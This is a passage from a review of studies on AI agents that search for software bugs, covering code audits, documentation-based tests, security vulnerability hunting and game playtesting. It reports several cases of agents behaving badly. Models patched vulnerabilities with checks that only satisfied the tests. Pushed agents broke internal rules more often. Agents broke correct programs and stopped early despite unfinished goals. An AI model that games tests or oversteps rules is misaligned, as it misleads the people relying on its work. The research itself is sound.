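| Reading the code only | 46% | 23 of 23 | 10.6 |

Opus found at least as many of the known bugs by reading the code as by using the application. But it also reported bugs in every clean project, and only about a tenth of its reports overall were correct. A model can find many possible bugs by reading code, then try them out to see which are real. This may be why Luna's score on SWEeper-Bench fell so little when it stopped opening the browser, since the benchmark rewards finding the bug and doesn't penalise false reports.

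Without the document describing the application, Opus's R-score also fell, from an average of 40.6 to 27.2. The document is partly a guide to where things are and partly an oracle, like the old bug reports that Su and colleagues' system depended on. Anyone who asks an agent to check an undocumented application should expect worse results.

Opus missed some bugs because it didn't recognize them and others because it didn't try the right test. In a countdown timer, each digit position showed two digits, one on top of the other. Opus noticed that there were twice as many digits as there should have been, but decided that it had caught the timer in the middle of an animation and reported no bugs in the project. In a diagram editor, it noticed that nothing looked selected after a click and that the "Delete Node" command seemed not to work, so it reported the command as broken. The command was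 fine, but a single click didn't select anything, so there was nothing to delete. Opus would have found the real bug if it had tried selecting the node by dragging a box around it.

Agents can also be resourceful in ways few human testers would be. GPT-5.5 had to test a space shooter in which a powerful enemy appears after two minutes and the game becomes harder once the player defeats it. Playing that far would have been slow and unreliable, so GPT-5.5 downloaded the game's code, added a way to read and change its internal values, and reloaded the page. It moved the clock forward to summon the enemy, reduced its health to almost nothing and destroyed it. The defeated enemy's bullets were still flying when the next round began, which was a bug.

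Neither Yao and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report a score for human testers, so it isn't clear how far 59% or 42.6 is below what a person would score. The Princeton researchers reproduced all 200 bugs by hand, but they knew what they were looking for. On the 102 projects, the final list included a substantial number of bugs that the agents found and the human testers had missed, so people working without the agents' help would not have had a perfect score either.

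## Auditing whole code repositories: PROBE

Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program, so researchers who want to score a search for bugs need a reference list to compare it with. Hong and colleagues made theirs by searching their web applications until they found nothing new. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the bugs that the developers who maintain each project later fixed.

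The team, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, took snapshots of 20 open-source repositories as of 1 January 2025. Language models then went through the 13,254 changes that developers made over the next 18 months, picked out the bug fixes, described each bug and checked that it had already existed on 1 January. This produced a list of 2,457 bugs. The agents received the snapshots without the later history, had no internet access, and had to report whatever bugs they could find.

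A report matched a known bug if fixing the cause of either would also have fixed the other. Simple measures of similarity ruled out most pairs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the rest. In repeated checks with 67 true matches, it found 65 or 66 each time and added at most one false match.

The answer key is less dependable. A GPT-5.6 Terra agent reviewed all 2,457 entries and rejected 209 (8.5%), for example because the bug had arrived after the freeze. The researchers checked 100 entries and rejected 12, while the agent had rejected 17 of the same 100. They agreed on only 6 of these rejections, so the researchers kept every entry. If about one entry in ten is wrong, the tested agents' true recall is slightly higher than the published figures. The check also illustrates the oracle problem, because the researchers and the model disagreed about 17 of the 100 entries even with the developers' fix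 in front of them.

### A few reports per session

The first and simplest setup gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna one session per repository and a short prompt asking for bugs. Sonnet filed 86 reports on the 20 repositories and Luna filed 65. They found less than 1% of the known bugs.

Paina and colleagues then divided up the work. A small program scored each file by its length, its number of functions and how much it interacted with other files. The highest-scoring files got a session each, and the program grouped the rest by directory, which made 740 sessions in all. In the full version, each session also received the text of its files, excerpts from related code, a description of the project and long instructions to report anything plausible. The number of reports per session, worked out from the published totals, hardly depends on how much code the agent had to cover:

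| How the agent searched | Sessions | Sonnet 5: recall (%) | Sonnet 5: reports per session | Luna: recall (%) | Luna: reports per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole repository, short prompt | 20 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Divided files, short prompt | 740 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Divided files, full instructions | 740 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 3.7 |

Recall rose roughly tenfold, and most of the gain came just from dividing up the repository. An agent filed three or four reports and stopped, whether it had a whole repository or a handful of files. Each of Sonnet's whole-repository sessions cost about eight times as much as a session of the full audit, so the low number of reports wasn't simply due to a lack of effort.

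The short prompt is a partial excuse. In it, Paina and colleagues asked for an audit but not for every bug, and said an empty list was acceptable. A human contractor might also have reported only the four worst problems. The researchers didn't give the long instructions to an agent with a whole repository, so it isn't clear how much asking for thoroughness would have helped.

But the program that divided the files contained no language model or information about bugs. Both agents had a command line, so either could have written a similar program, or just listed the files and worked through them. They could evidently find many more bugs than they reported, but they didn't organise a search that would find them. The tester who had to keep prompting Claude Opus 4.5 faced much the same weakness. Changing the harness doesn't necessarily fix it. On SWE-sweep, Lieret and colleagues saw no clear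 advantage from running models in Codex or Claude Code instead of a minimal harness.

Dividing up the files for the agent is an easy and effective remedy for anyone who just wants to find bugs. But the higher scores are weaker evidence about undirected work, because the agent didn't decide what to cover or when it had covered enough. The remedy also works partly because code is already divided into files. Bach's charter, which asks whether there is any way to corrupt a saved file, doesn't come with a list of places to look, so a tester would have to make one.

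### Effort and cost

These are the results for the nine models that audited all 20 repositories with the full instructions, some at more than one level of reasoning effort. The validity figures come from a separate check, which did not cover every setting:

| Model | Effort | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Valid (%) | Reports | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 20.8 | 6.7 | – | 8,285 | 1,185 |
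| GPT-5.6 Luna | extra high | 17.3 | 7.1 | – | 6,636 | 131 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium | 16.9 | 6.7 | 95 | 6,675 | 678 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | high | 15.9 | 4.8 | 71 | 8,372 | 164 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | high | 15.8 | 7.0 | 89 | 6,029 | 120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | high | 15.2 | 8.1 | 94 | 5,019 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 11.0 | 6.9 | 95 | 4,204 | 655 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium | 9.8 | 6.4 | 73 | 3,867 | 493 |
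| GPT-5.6 Terra | medium | 9.1 | 7.6 | 93 | 3,093 | 224 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | medium | 7.9 | 5.8 | 64 | 3,472 | 421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium | 7.6 | 7.0 | 89 | 2,774 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low | 5.3 | 6.5 | – | 2,027 | 8 |

Recall depended mostly on how many reports an agent filed (the correlation was 0.94). With more reasoning, Luna's recall more than tripled, but its reports were about as likely to match a maintainer's fix as before. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recovered known bugs for about 20 cents each, compared with about $2.30 for Sol at high effort.

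Even 20.8% is far below the best pass rate on web applications, where the search was much narrower. Paina and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. They ran Claude Opus 5 on only five repositories, where it recovered 21.2% of the known bugs, about the same as Sol at medium effort.

Some of the models may have seen the fixes in training. The agents weren't clearly more likely to find bugs that maintainers had fixed early, which suggests that memory helped little. Three models have no published training cut-off, so this check can't rule out that they had seen all the fixes. But memory would have raised their scores, so it can't explain the low recall.

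### Valid reports outside the answer key

Precision never exceeded 8.1%. The answer key contains only the bugs that maintainers fixed in 18 months, so a report of a real bug they hadn't fixed counts as a false positive. The low precision therefore doesn't show that over nine in ten reports were wrong, as it would have in most of the earlier studies.

To estimate the size of this effect, Paina and colleagues fitted curves to the pace at which the fixes had arrived. They predicted that maintainers would fix between about 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. A perfect finder that listed exactly those bugs would have a precision of:

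- 2,457 ÷ 5,200 = 47%, if the list covered the bugs fixed within five years
- 2,457 ÷ 9,400 = 26%, if it covered those fixed within ten

The best curve predicted fixes accurately over the period the researchers could check. When fitted to the first half of the fixes, it predicted 1,008 bugs in the second half, and there were 1,049. The curves diverge over longer periods, with estimates of how many bugs maintainers would ever fix ranging from 13,000 to nearly 750,000. The 26% therefore depends on ignoring any bug that would take longer than ten years to fix.

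A panel of model judges also examined 100 reports from each of nine agents. The judges had to try to demonstrate each bug with input that a real user might supply. They confirmed 96% of the reports that matched the answer key and 84% of those that didn't, or about 85% overall.

This is probably a little generous. One of the researchers graded 180 of the same reports without seeing the panel's verdicts. Where both reached a decision, they agreed 93% of the time, but in all nine disagreements the panel accepted a report that the researcher rejected. The researcher was also unsure about 43 reports, 35 of which the panel accepted. Leaving out undecided cases, the panel accepted 86% of the 180 and the researcher 75%, so by either count most of the reports describe real bugs.

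Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, found less encouraging results. Several models that had to repeatedly look for and fix bugs kept reporting them in programs that had none, and they broke correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. The two results are compatible because large repositories contain thousands of real bugs, so an agent that always reports something will often be right there, but it will always be wrong in a bug-free program.

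An agent that keeps searching the same code should eventually run into this problem too. Ten Luna runs produced 7,472 different findings, and nearly a quarter of these first appeared in the last five runs. The statistical model that best fitted the runs implies that new findings would never stop arriving, although the code can contain only so many bugs. If it contains U real bugs and the agent has made K different findings, then:

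- Share of false findings ≥ 1 − U/K

If there were 5,000 real bugs, for example, at least a third of Luna's findings would have to be false. Reports that recur in every run match a maintainer's fix more often (10.5%) than reports from a single run (7.0%). Pooling runs recovers more of the known bugs. Five runs of Muse Spark together recovered 26.7% of them, more than any single run of any model.

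### What agents notice

Paina and colleagues had models sort all the bugs into 33 types. These are some of the largest differences:

| Type of bug | Maintainers' fixes (%) | Agents' reports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9 | 18.5 |
| Mishandled empty, zero or similar value | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| Supported kind of input left out | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1 | 0.7 |
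| Wrong description of a public function's data types | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Suppose a calendar program accepts dates in four formats, but the code that sorts events handles only three. Each line of the sorting code may be correct, so a reader has to know about the fourth format to notice the bug, and that format may appear only in another file or in the manual. By contrast, a comparison that uses "greater than" instead of "at least" looks suspicious on its own.

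Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one operating system (10.8% compared with 4.7%), or only when a person looks at the output or works through a series of actions (3.8% compared with 0.7%). An agent that mostly reads code would have trouble finding these.

The agents also tended to find the same bugs. Within a given type of bug, one Luna run typically overlapped with another about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. When all nine Luna runs had found a known bug, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when none had. Some bugs are easier to find than others, so human testers would show part of this pattern too. Still, judging by the jEdit experiment, adding a second model brings less variety than adding a second person.

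However, some of the contrast with maintainers may come from the study's setup. The long instructions told the agents to spend their time reading code rather than building tests, and gave them a checklist that included off-by-one errors, empty inputs and missing values, which are close to the types the agents over-reported. The mix of projects also differs. One repository, the SQL parser sqlglot, supplied 21% of the maintainers' fixes but, judging by the published scores, only about 3% of the agents' reports. A parser that has to handle many SQL dialects probably has unusually many left-out cases.

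### Which bugs matter

Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid bugs unfixed for at least a decade. Perhaps the agents can't tell which bugs are important, but they may also be finding important bugs that people overlook.

Choosing what deserves attention is part of any inquiry. Bach pursued the photo editor's memory setting because the requirements included stability. A maintainer has similar guidance from knowing who uses the program and hearing from them when it breaks. The agents had a description of the project but no users' complaints. A human auditor with only the code would also lack those complaints, and the study included no human auditor for comparison.

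Paina and colleagues argue that the answer key reflects maintainers' priorities, because if maintainers had merely run out of time, the bugs they left behind would be of the same types as those they fixed. This is a reasonable argument against lack of time as the only cause, but it doesn't account for bugs that nobody has noticed. A user will complain the same day about a date format that doesn't work, but may never notice slightly wrong totals, which could do more harm. To tell whether maintainers left bugs because they considered them unimportant or because they didn't know about them, somebody would have to show them the agents' reports and see which bugs they fixed.

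The long instructions make it even harder to judge how well the agents recognize important bugs, because the agents were told to include doubtful findings and leave the filtering to others. The whole-repository sessions are better evidence because the agents chose a few bugs to report. Their precision was much higher there, at 17.4% for Sonnet and 32.3% for Luna. Luna's figure is within the range that Paina and colleagues estimated for a perfect finder, but it is based on only 65 reports, which may describe the most conspicuous bugs rather than the most important ones. Still, it suggests that agents left to themselves are better at choosing which bugs to report than at deciding when to stop looking.

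LogicStar has a commercial interest in the question. In a June post, it promoted its bug finder as better than Claude Code at finding the bugs "that matter" (LogicStar, 2026). The PROBE comparison doesn't include that product.

Whichever explanation is right, maintainers would have trouble using the full output. DeepSeek produced about 4,700 valid reports for $73. At the rate these projects fixed old bugs, working through the reports would take nearly three years, so someone would have to rank them first.

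### Tests from documentation: TestExplora

Bugs like the calendar's are easier to recognise with a statement of what the program should do. *TestExplora*, from Microsoft (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), gave models such a statement and asked them to write tests that would expose unknown bugs. Its 2,389 tasks come from 482 Python repositories. Each task names certain functions and supplies their documentation, but gives no hint that anything is wrong. A test exposes the bug if it fails on the original code and passes on the repaired code.

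In the black-box version, the model is given only how to call the functions and what they should do. In the white-box version, it is also given the functions' code and the code they depend on. Of six models tried on the full set, GPT-5-mini did best, exposing 5.2% of the bugs without the code and 7.5% with it. On a smaller set of 330 fixes with better documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16.1% and GPT-5 15.2% with the code. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

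The scoring rule is a little unclear. The paper's formula requires only one good test, but its discussion of the results assumes that a single wrong test makes the whole set fail. If the researchers applied the stricter rule, the scores understate how often a model exposed the bug.

Most of the tests described the right behaviour. About 88% of Sonnet's passed on the repaired code. But they ran only 47% of the lines the repair changed, so many could only confirm things that already worked.

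GPT-5-mini's score rose from 12.8% to 17.3% when it could explore the repository as an agent, and to 29.7% with five attempts. Exploring barely changed how much of the repaired code its tests reached, but the share of tests that passed on that code rose from 78% to 94%. This suggests that exploring mainly helped the agent work out what the functions were supposed to do.

The models also had more help than a tester could usually expect. They were told which functions the developers' own test for the bug had called, and were asked to test those. Few of the functions had adequate documentation, so Liu and colleagues had another agent write it from the repaired code. A check using GPT-5 flagged only 16 of 1,552 cases in which this gave away the repair. But documentation based on the repaired code is likely to describe the correct behaviour more fully than developers' documentation normally does.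 In the black-box version, GPT-5-mini scored 6 points higher with it than with the developers' own documentation.

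## Searching for security flaws and broken guarantees

AI has had its greatest success at finding bugs in security, where it looks for vulnerabilities, the bugs that an attacker could use. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser. LWN's *Firefox* quotes Mozilla as saying it had found "no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find" that the model couldn't. A system based on Google's Gemini models helped the company fix more than 1,000 security bugs in two Chrome updates. One vulnerability that the system found was 13 years old, according to Mehrotra's *Google’s AI is digging up Chrome bugs that humans missed for years* (2026).

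Nobody knows how many flaws these searches missed, so the totals can't be compared with the recall of about 20% on PROBE. The totals are still large for programs that experts had been searching for years. One likely reason is that security researchers can often use a program to detect the failure, whereas agents testing phone and web apps missed many bugs because they didn't recognise the failure.

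### Oracles that a machine can apply

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Its oracle is the rule that a program shouldn't crash, so it works without any information about what the program is for.

Many memory errors don't cause a crash, or don't cause one immediately. If a program tries to read an eleventh item from a ten-item list, it gets whatever is stored next in memory and may keep running with that value for some time. A memory-error detector adds checks that stop the program at the bad read and print a report, so a fuzzer can detect a fault it would otherwise have missed.

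A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every input. For example, sorting a list that is already sorted should change nothing:

- sort(sort(L)) = sort(L), for every list L

A testing library generates many lists and looks for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, something is wrong, and nobody had to work out the right answer for that list in advance. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the sort works, because a "sort" that returned every list unchanged would pass, and so would one that always returned an empty list. To rule these out, the test's author has to think of two more rules: no item may be smaller than the one before it, and the output must contain the same items as the input.

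### BigSleep and Fuzzilli

If automatic confirmation explains much of the success in security, a fuzzer should also do well wherever crashes reveal the flaws. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two systems that Google uses to search V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for programs like V8. BigSleep is an agent that reviews new changes to the code once a day and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Both submit their results to a program called ClusterFuzz, which sorts the crashes and files bug reports. Here are their totals for April to September 2026:

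| Reports | BigSleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All | 441 | 316 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates or intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

Either system can look clearly better, depending on the row. BigSleep's total includes many real problems with V8's configuration that mattered little for security. Fuzzilli's total includes duplicates that ClusterFuzz missed, probably because the same bug had produced slightly different crash reports. Groß calls the last row roughly a tie, and its gap of eight could easily be due to chance. He couldn't compare the cost per bug because Google hasn't tuned either system to keep it low.

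So Fuzzilli, which has no understanding of V8's purpose, did about as well as BigSleep, a language model that could read the code. This supports the explanation, although Fuzzilli is a mature tool whose designers know a lot about JavaScript engines. BigSleep also had less to decide than a tester with a charter, because Google told it to review the new changes.

The two systems found partly different bugs. Project Zero, the Google security team that ran the comparison, found a 25% overlap in the bugs they reported. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. A likely reason is that both systems search the same code while developers are fixing it. If both could find the same ten bugs, but developers fixed seven of them as soon as the first report arrived, only three would be reported by both. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023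 to test how far the two systems could have found the same ones, and got an overlap of about 60%.

The higher figure is probably a better guide to what the systems can find, and the lower one to what each adds in practice. Even at 60%, two in five vulnerabilities could be found by only one system. SecurityWeek reported an earlier example, in which BigSleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing then failed to find. But Google had given the agent a substantial hint by showing it a recently repaired vulnerability and asking it to look for something similar.

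### Triggering a known flaw

Google's totals don't include flaws that both systems missed. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured success rates on 344 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed: 103 in V8, 104 in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 137 in the Linux kernel. For each, an agent had to produce an input that triggered the flaw in the version before the fix. Codex with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58%. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it completed. GLM-5, which anyone can download, solved only 13 tasks. Newer models have replaced all three.

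Each task involved one flaw that the researchers already knew about, so these percentages measure how well agents trigger a failure once much of the choice of target has been made for them. Triggering a failure is itself hard. For example, a flaw in a JavaScript engine may appear only after the engine has optimised a piece of code in a particular way, and the agent can't set that state directly.

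Lee and colleagues also found that a crash shows something has gone wrong, but attributing it to a particular bug takes some interpretation. An agent may reach the right flaw by a route that the developers' repair didn't close, and its input will then crash both the faulty version and the repaired one. Accepting only inputs that crash the faulty version but not the repaired one would wrongly reject that answer. So the researchers ran each input on the faulty version, the repaired version and a later one, and had a language model decide whether the evidence pointed to the right flaw. Its verdicts had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%.

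### Bugs that break a rule without crashing

Fuzzers do much worse when a program gives the wrong answer without any visible error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule about how it should work. Developers often don't write these rules down. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the experiment, which used 21 old bugs from SQLite and three programs that compress data or handle images. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code, either alone or with the rule that the bug broke. It had three runs at each bug with each method and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run.

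The researchers counted a bug as found if any input gave different results in the faulty and repaired versions. The model never had the repaired version and got no score until the run was over.

| Method | Found with the code only | Found with the code and the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to prove the code correct, in ordinary language | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

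The team also tried symbolic execution, in which a program treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would produce a given result. This method found nothing from the code alone. In a later trial, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic engine confirmed only two.

An agent can supply some of its own oracles. Without a crash to detect, fuzzing found almost nothing, while the agent still found about half the bugs by working out what the code was supposed to do. Giving the agent the rule nearly doubled its results, even though it still had no feedback on its answers. It may have seen some of these bugs in training, but that would have helped it with or without the rule.

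Part of the gain may have come from a narrower search, though, because a rule that two particular functions must always agree also shows the agent which functions to read. The grading was lenient too. With 1,000 inputs per run, a model could sometimes trigger a failure without understanding the rule, but the researchers assumed that a successful input reflected sound reasoning.

Newer models needed the hint less. With only the code to review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found 5, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Agents are evidently getting better at inferring what a program should do, at least for well-known software whose purpose is clear.

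### Agents that write the rules

Property-based testing lets an agent turn a rule it has inferred into an automated check. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built an open-source library that lets coding agents do this. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) reports that the company used the library to find 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems.

In property-based testing, whoever writes the test chooses a rule, states it in a form that a computer can check, and describes the inputs it applies to. The library then generates inputs and records any that break the rule. When an agent writes the test, the agent makes the creative choice of a rule, but it can't simply declare that the code looks fine, because the library runs the check. However, Datadog is reporting on its own tool, and a count of the bugs found doesn't show how many the agents missed or how many of their rules were wrong.

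Testing a function against a wrong rule can produce a false alarm that looks like proof of a bug. For example, an agent might assume that sorting a list of people by surname will keep everyone called Smith in the original order. Only some sorting functions guarantee this. If the function being tested doesn't, the testing library may find a list that breaks the rule. The failure will be reproducible, but it will come from the agent's mistaken assumption rather than a bug in the function.

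Anthropic ran a similar agent on popular Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and Pandas. The agent produced hundreds of potential bugs. To avoid burdening maintainers with false reports, Anthropic had each one reviewed before reporting it, in a process it described as more laborious than its own code reviews.

A formal proof also depends on a good rule, although it covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A computer can check every step of such a proof, but not whether the property was the one that users needed.

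### Investigating an odd result

*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three Python toolkits for building agents, in which it is hard to tell whether an error message indicates a bug. Failures in such programs usually raise an exception, an error that other code can catch and handle. Python should raise an exception when a user asks it to convert the word "apple" into a number, but the same exception would be a bug if the input were "12". Some failures raise no exception.

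LogicHunter first reads the toolkit's documentation, the data types it accepts and examples of real use. It then writes tests with unusual but allowed inputs, so an exception is less likely to be a correct rejection of bad input. Each test also specifies the expected result. For instance, one test gives a function a mixture of tool calls, requests the first call to a particular tool and checks that the function returns something. Without that check, the test would miss a function that wrongly returned nothing.

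In LogicHunter, an agent investigates odd test results. It can look up documentation, follow the code across functions, and run small experiments to check the program's intermediate values. LogicHunter reports a bug only if repeated judgements agree with high confidence. It found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26. The agent's verdicts had a precision of 91%, compared with 29% for the best alternative, a model that judged from a fixed set of information.

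Bach's experiments with the photo editor's memory limit were much the same kind of work. The gap between 91% and 29% suggests that part of the weakness at recognising failures comes from judging too early, on too little evidence. But LogicHunter's software determined when there was something to investigate and removed repeated results beforehand, so the agent did not have to notice, during other work, that something deserved a second look.

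### The backlog

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives security researchers access to its strongest models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports what had become of the findings by 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Total that Anthropic counted | 37,966 |
| Listed in its public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
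| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes in eight weeks, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by VulnCheck, a security company that has been critical of Glasswing. On 8 October Anthropic said that it had more than 29,000 candidate findings, that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, and that it was limited by its "human capacity to validate these findings". It has since sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for all findings.

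Triage means deciding which reports are real, which are new and which are urgent, and an automatic oracle does only a little of it. A memory-error detector can confirm a bad read, but it can't determine whether an attacker could cause one or whether someone has already reported the bug. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 of the reports and assessed 34. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were of low severity, with 9 still undecided. Anthropic puts its overall true-positive rate at 94.2%. One project may not be typical, and experts have searched curl so thoroughly that it may have fewer real flaws left to find, which would raise the share of false reports.

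The project has achieved more than the 217 fixes indicate. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of flaws the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, so it leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Earlier that year, Anthropic said that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

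Companies with large security teams seem able to keep up with vulnerability reports much better than volunteers. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using models to automate triage and patching for Chrome, as well as to search for flaws. Unfixed vulnerabilities are more worrying than the mostly ordinary bugs left unfixed in PROBE, because attackers can run similar searches.

Language models may not repair security flaws reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Both had a low success rate. They often closed some of the routes to a flaw and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. By contrast, agents in SWEeper-Bench repaired 96% of web application bugs from a description.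 Those agents had to make one feature work again, while a security patch has to block every known way of reaching the flaw. A test that tries only one of those ways will pass a repair that blocks only that one.

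## Playing an unreleased game and reporting its bugs

Chrome, Firefox and SQLite are so widely discussed that a model knows a great deal about them before it starts looking for flaws. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026), who work at the game company Riot Games, used Dogwood, an unpublished role-playing game that no model could have read about. The player explores a 3D world, talks to characters, collects equipment and fights turn-based battles. Dogwood has no online walkthroughs, unlike Pokémon and Minecraft, but a model could still use what it knew about role-playing games in general, such as that villagers hand out quests and that armour is worth buying.

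The agent, Buddy, consists of an ordinary language model, an ordinary harness (Codex or Hermes Agent) and tools for playing the game. For the full game, its instructions were to "win the game".

Buddy perceives Dogwood mostly as text. It can look up its health, its possessions, what its current quests require, and which characters and objects are nearby. It can also ask for a screenshot or study the game's map. It acts through commands such as walking to a place, talking to a character or fetching an item, and the game works out the route and reports what happened. Buddy needs these reports because it doesn't always reach the place it sets out for. If the game reports that a wall is in the way, Buddy has to try something else. It can also save the names of places it may want to return to.

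The tools show only what is close by, so Buddy has to search for anything further away. It can write short programs for this, such as one that visits several likely spots on the map and stops when a certain enemy comes into view.

### Reminders to keep going

An agent's turn ends when the model stops using tools and writes a closing message. If Buddy's goal is still open at that point, the software prompts the model either to mark the goal as complete or to carry on. In one run, GPT-6 Astra ended each of its first two turns even though it wrote in its summaries that the invasion it was supposed to stop was still unresolved. It completed the story after the reminders.

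A reminder like this doesn't suggest where to go or what to try, but the game itself provides a lot of direction. Its characters say what they want, its quest log lists what remains to be done, and its designers built it to lead a player to the end. The game also records when a quest is complete, so Buddy's claim to have finished can be checked. An agent auditing a code repository has no comparable sign that there is more to find.

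Maniar and Banatt didn't try Buddy without the reminders, so their study can't show how much the reminders helped. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested the idea on duller work, in which an agent had to collect between 10 and 100 matching items from a code repository. These are GPT-5.4's success rates in two simple harnesses:

| What the harness did | First harness (%) | Second harness (%) |
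|---|---|---|
| Let the agent stop when it liked | 31 | 17 |
| Refused to let it stop early | 47 | 22 |
| Also kept track of its searches and submissions | 69 | 78 |

In a second set of tasks, all small checks and edits, the agents never reached the target when the harness only kept them from stopping. With a record of finished and unfinished items, they reached it 25% to 50% of the time. Dogwood's quest log is such a record, which may be why a simple reminder was enough there, but a tester with a charter would have to keep her own.

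Pushing an agent to persist can also make it more likely to break rules. In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which used Hermes Agent for office work, instructions to finish and up to six reminders raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41 and the share of runs that broke a rule in an internal document from 32% to 44%.

### Winning the game

To finish Dogwood, an agent had to pass 18 milestones, 11 in the main quest and 7 in another called the Hero's Path. The main results list 12 successes in 13 attempts by five models. The paper's appendix lists one more attempt, by DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision, which also failed, so 12 out of 14 is a fairer count. The agents passed 13 and 14 milestones in the two failed runs. The successful runs took between 22 minutes and two and a half hours, at a median cost of $0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $13.60 for GPT-6 Astra.

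In all these runs, the character was invincible and won every fight instantly, so a player could fail only by getting lost or giving up.

Maniar and Banatt also describe one run by GPT-6 Astra with normal combat. A first wave of bandits left its character with 42 of 110 health points and no potion, and then a second wave arrived. It tried to flee four times and escaped with 5 points left. It went back to the castle, bought a helmet and throwable poison, hired two allies, and then returned and beat both waves. Nobody had suggested shopping or recruiting. Along the way, it also corrected a note after finding that a building it remembered as an inn was a burned-out house. This is only one run, and the game was designed to reward preparation, but Astra did use a bad result to revise both its plan and its understanding of the game world.

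Buddy's behaviour also depends on the personality its instructions describe. It finished by confronting the Goblin King when told to win through heroic conquest, and through diplomacy when told to avoid needless conflict. Changing the personality may be an easy way to get some of the variety that helps groups of human testers. It gives weaker evidence of how real players would behave. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, points out that nobody has validated a personality prompt as a model of a population of players.

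Once Buddy has completed a quest, a coding agent can turn the record of the run into a script that repeats the run without a model. One script finishes the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Bach considers scripts useful for this kind of repeated check, but here an agent explores the game and writes the script.

### Quests with planted bugs

To measure how well models find bugs, Maniar and Banatt built BugGym, a set of 48 quests (or small groups of related quests) in Dogwood. Each has a clean version and a version with one planted bug, so each model played 96 times. Each assignment named the character who gives the quest and the place to start. The model had to complete the quest and report any problems it saw, without access to the game's code.

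The researchers sorted the bugs into seven types. One is irreversible actions, such as letting a player destroy an item that the quest requires. Another is wrong directions, where the instructions don't match what the player has to do. A third is poor balance. If an enemy should drop a key item half the time but does so only 0.5% of the time, a player will need an average of 200 fights to get it instead of 2. The player can still complete the quest, and the program runs as coded, so an agent has to judge that no designer would want such a low drop rate.

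In all, 37 of the planted bugs break the game's mechanics or progress, and the other 11 are design concerns, which affect how the game communicates, how balanced it is or how it looks. These are the results:

| Model | Reports | Planted bugs found (of 48) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Other bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 31 | 64.6 | 98.5 | 11 |
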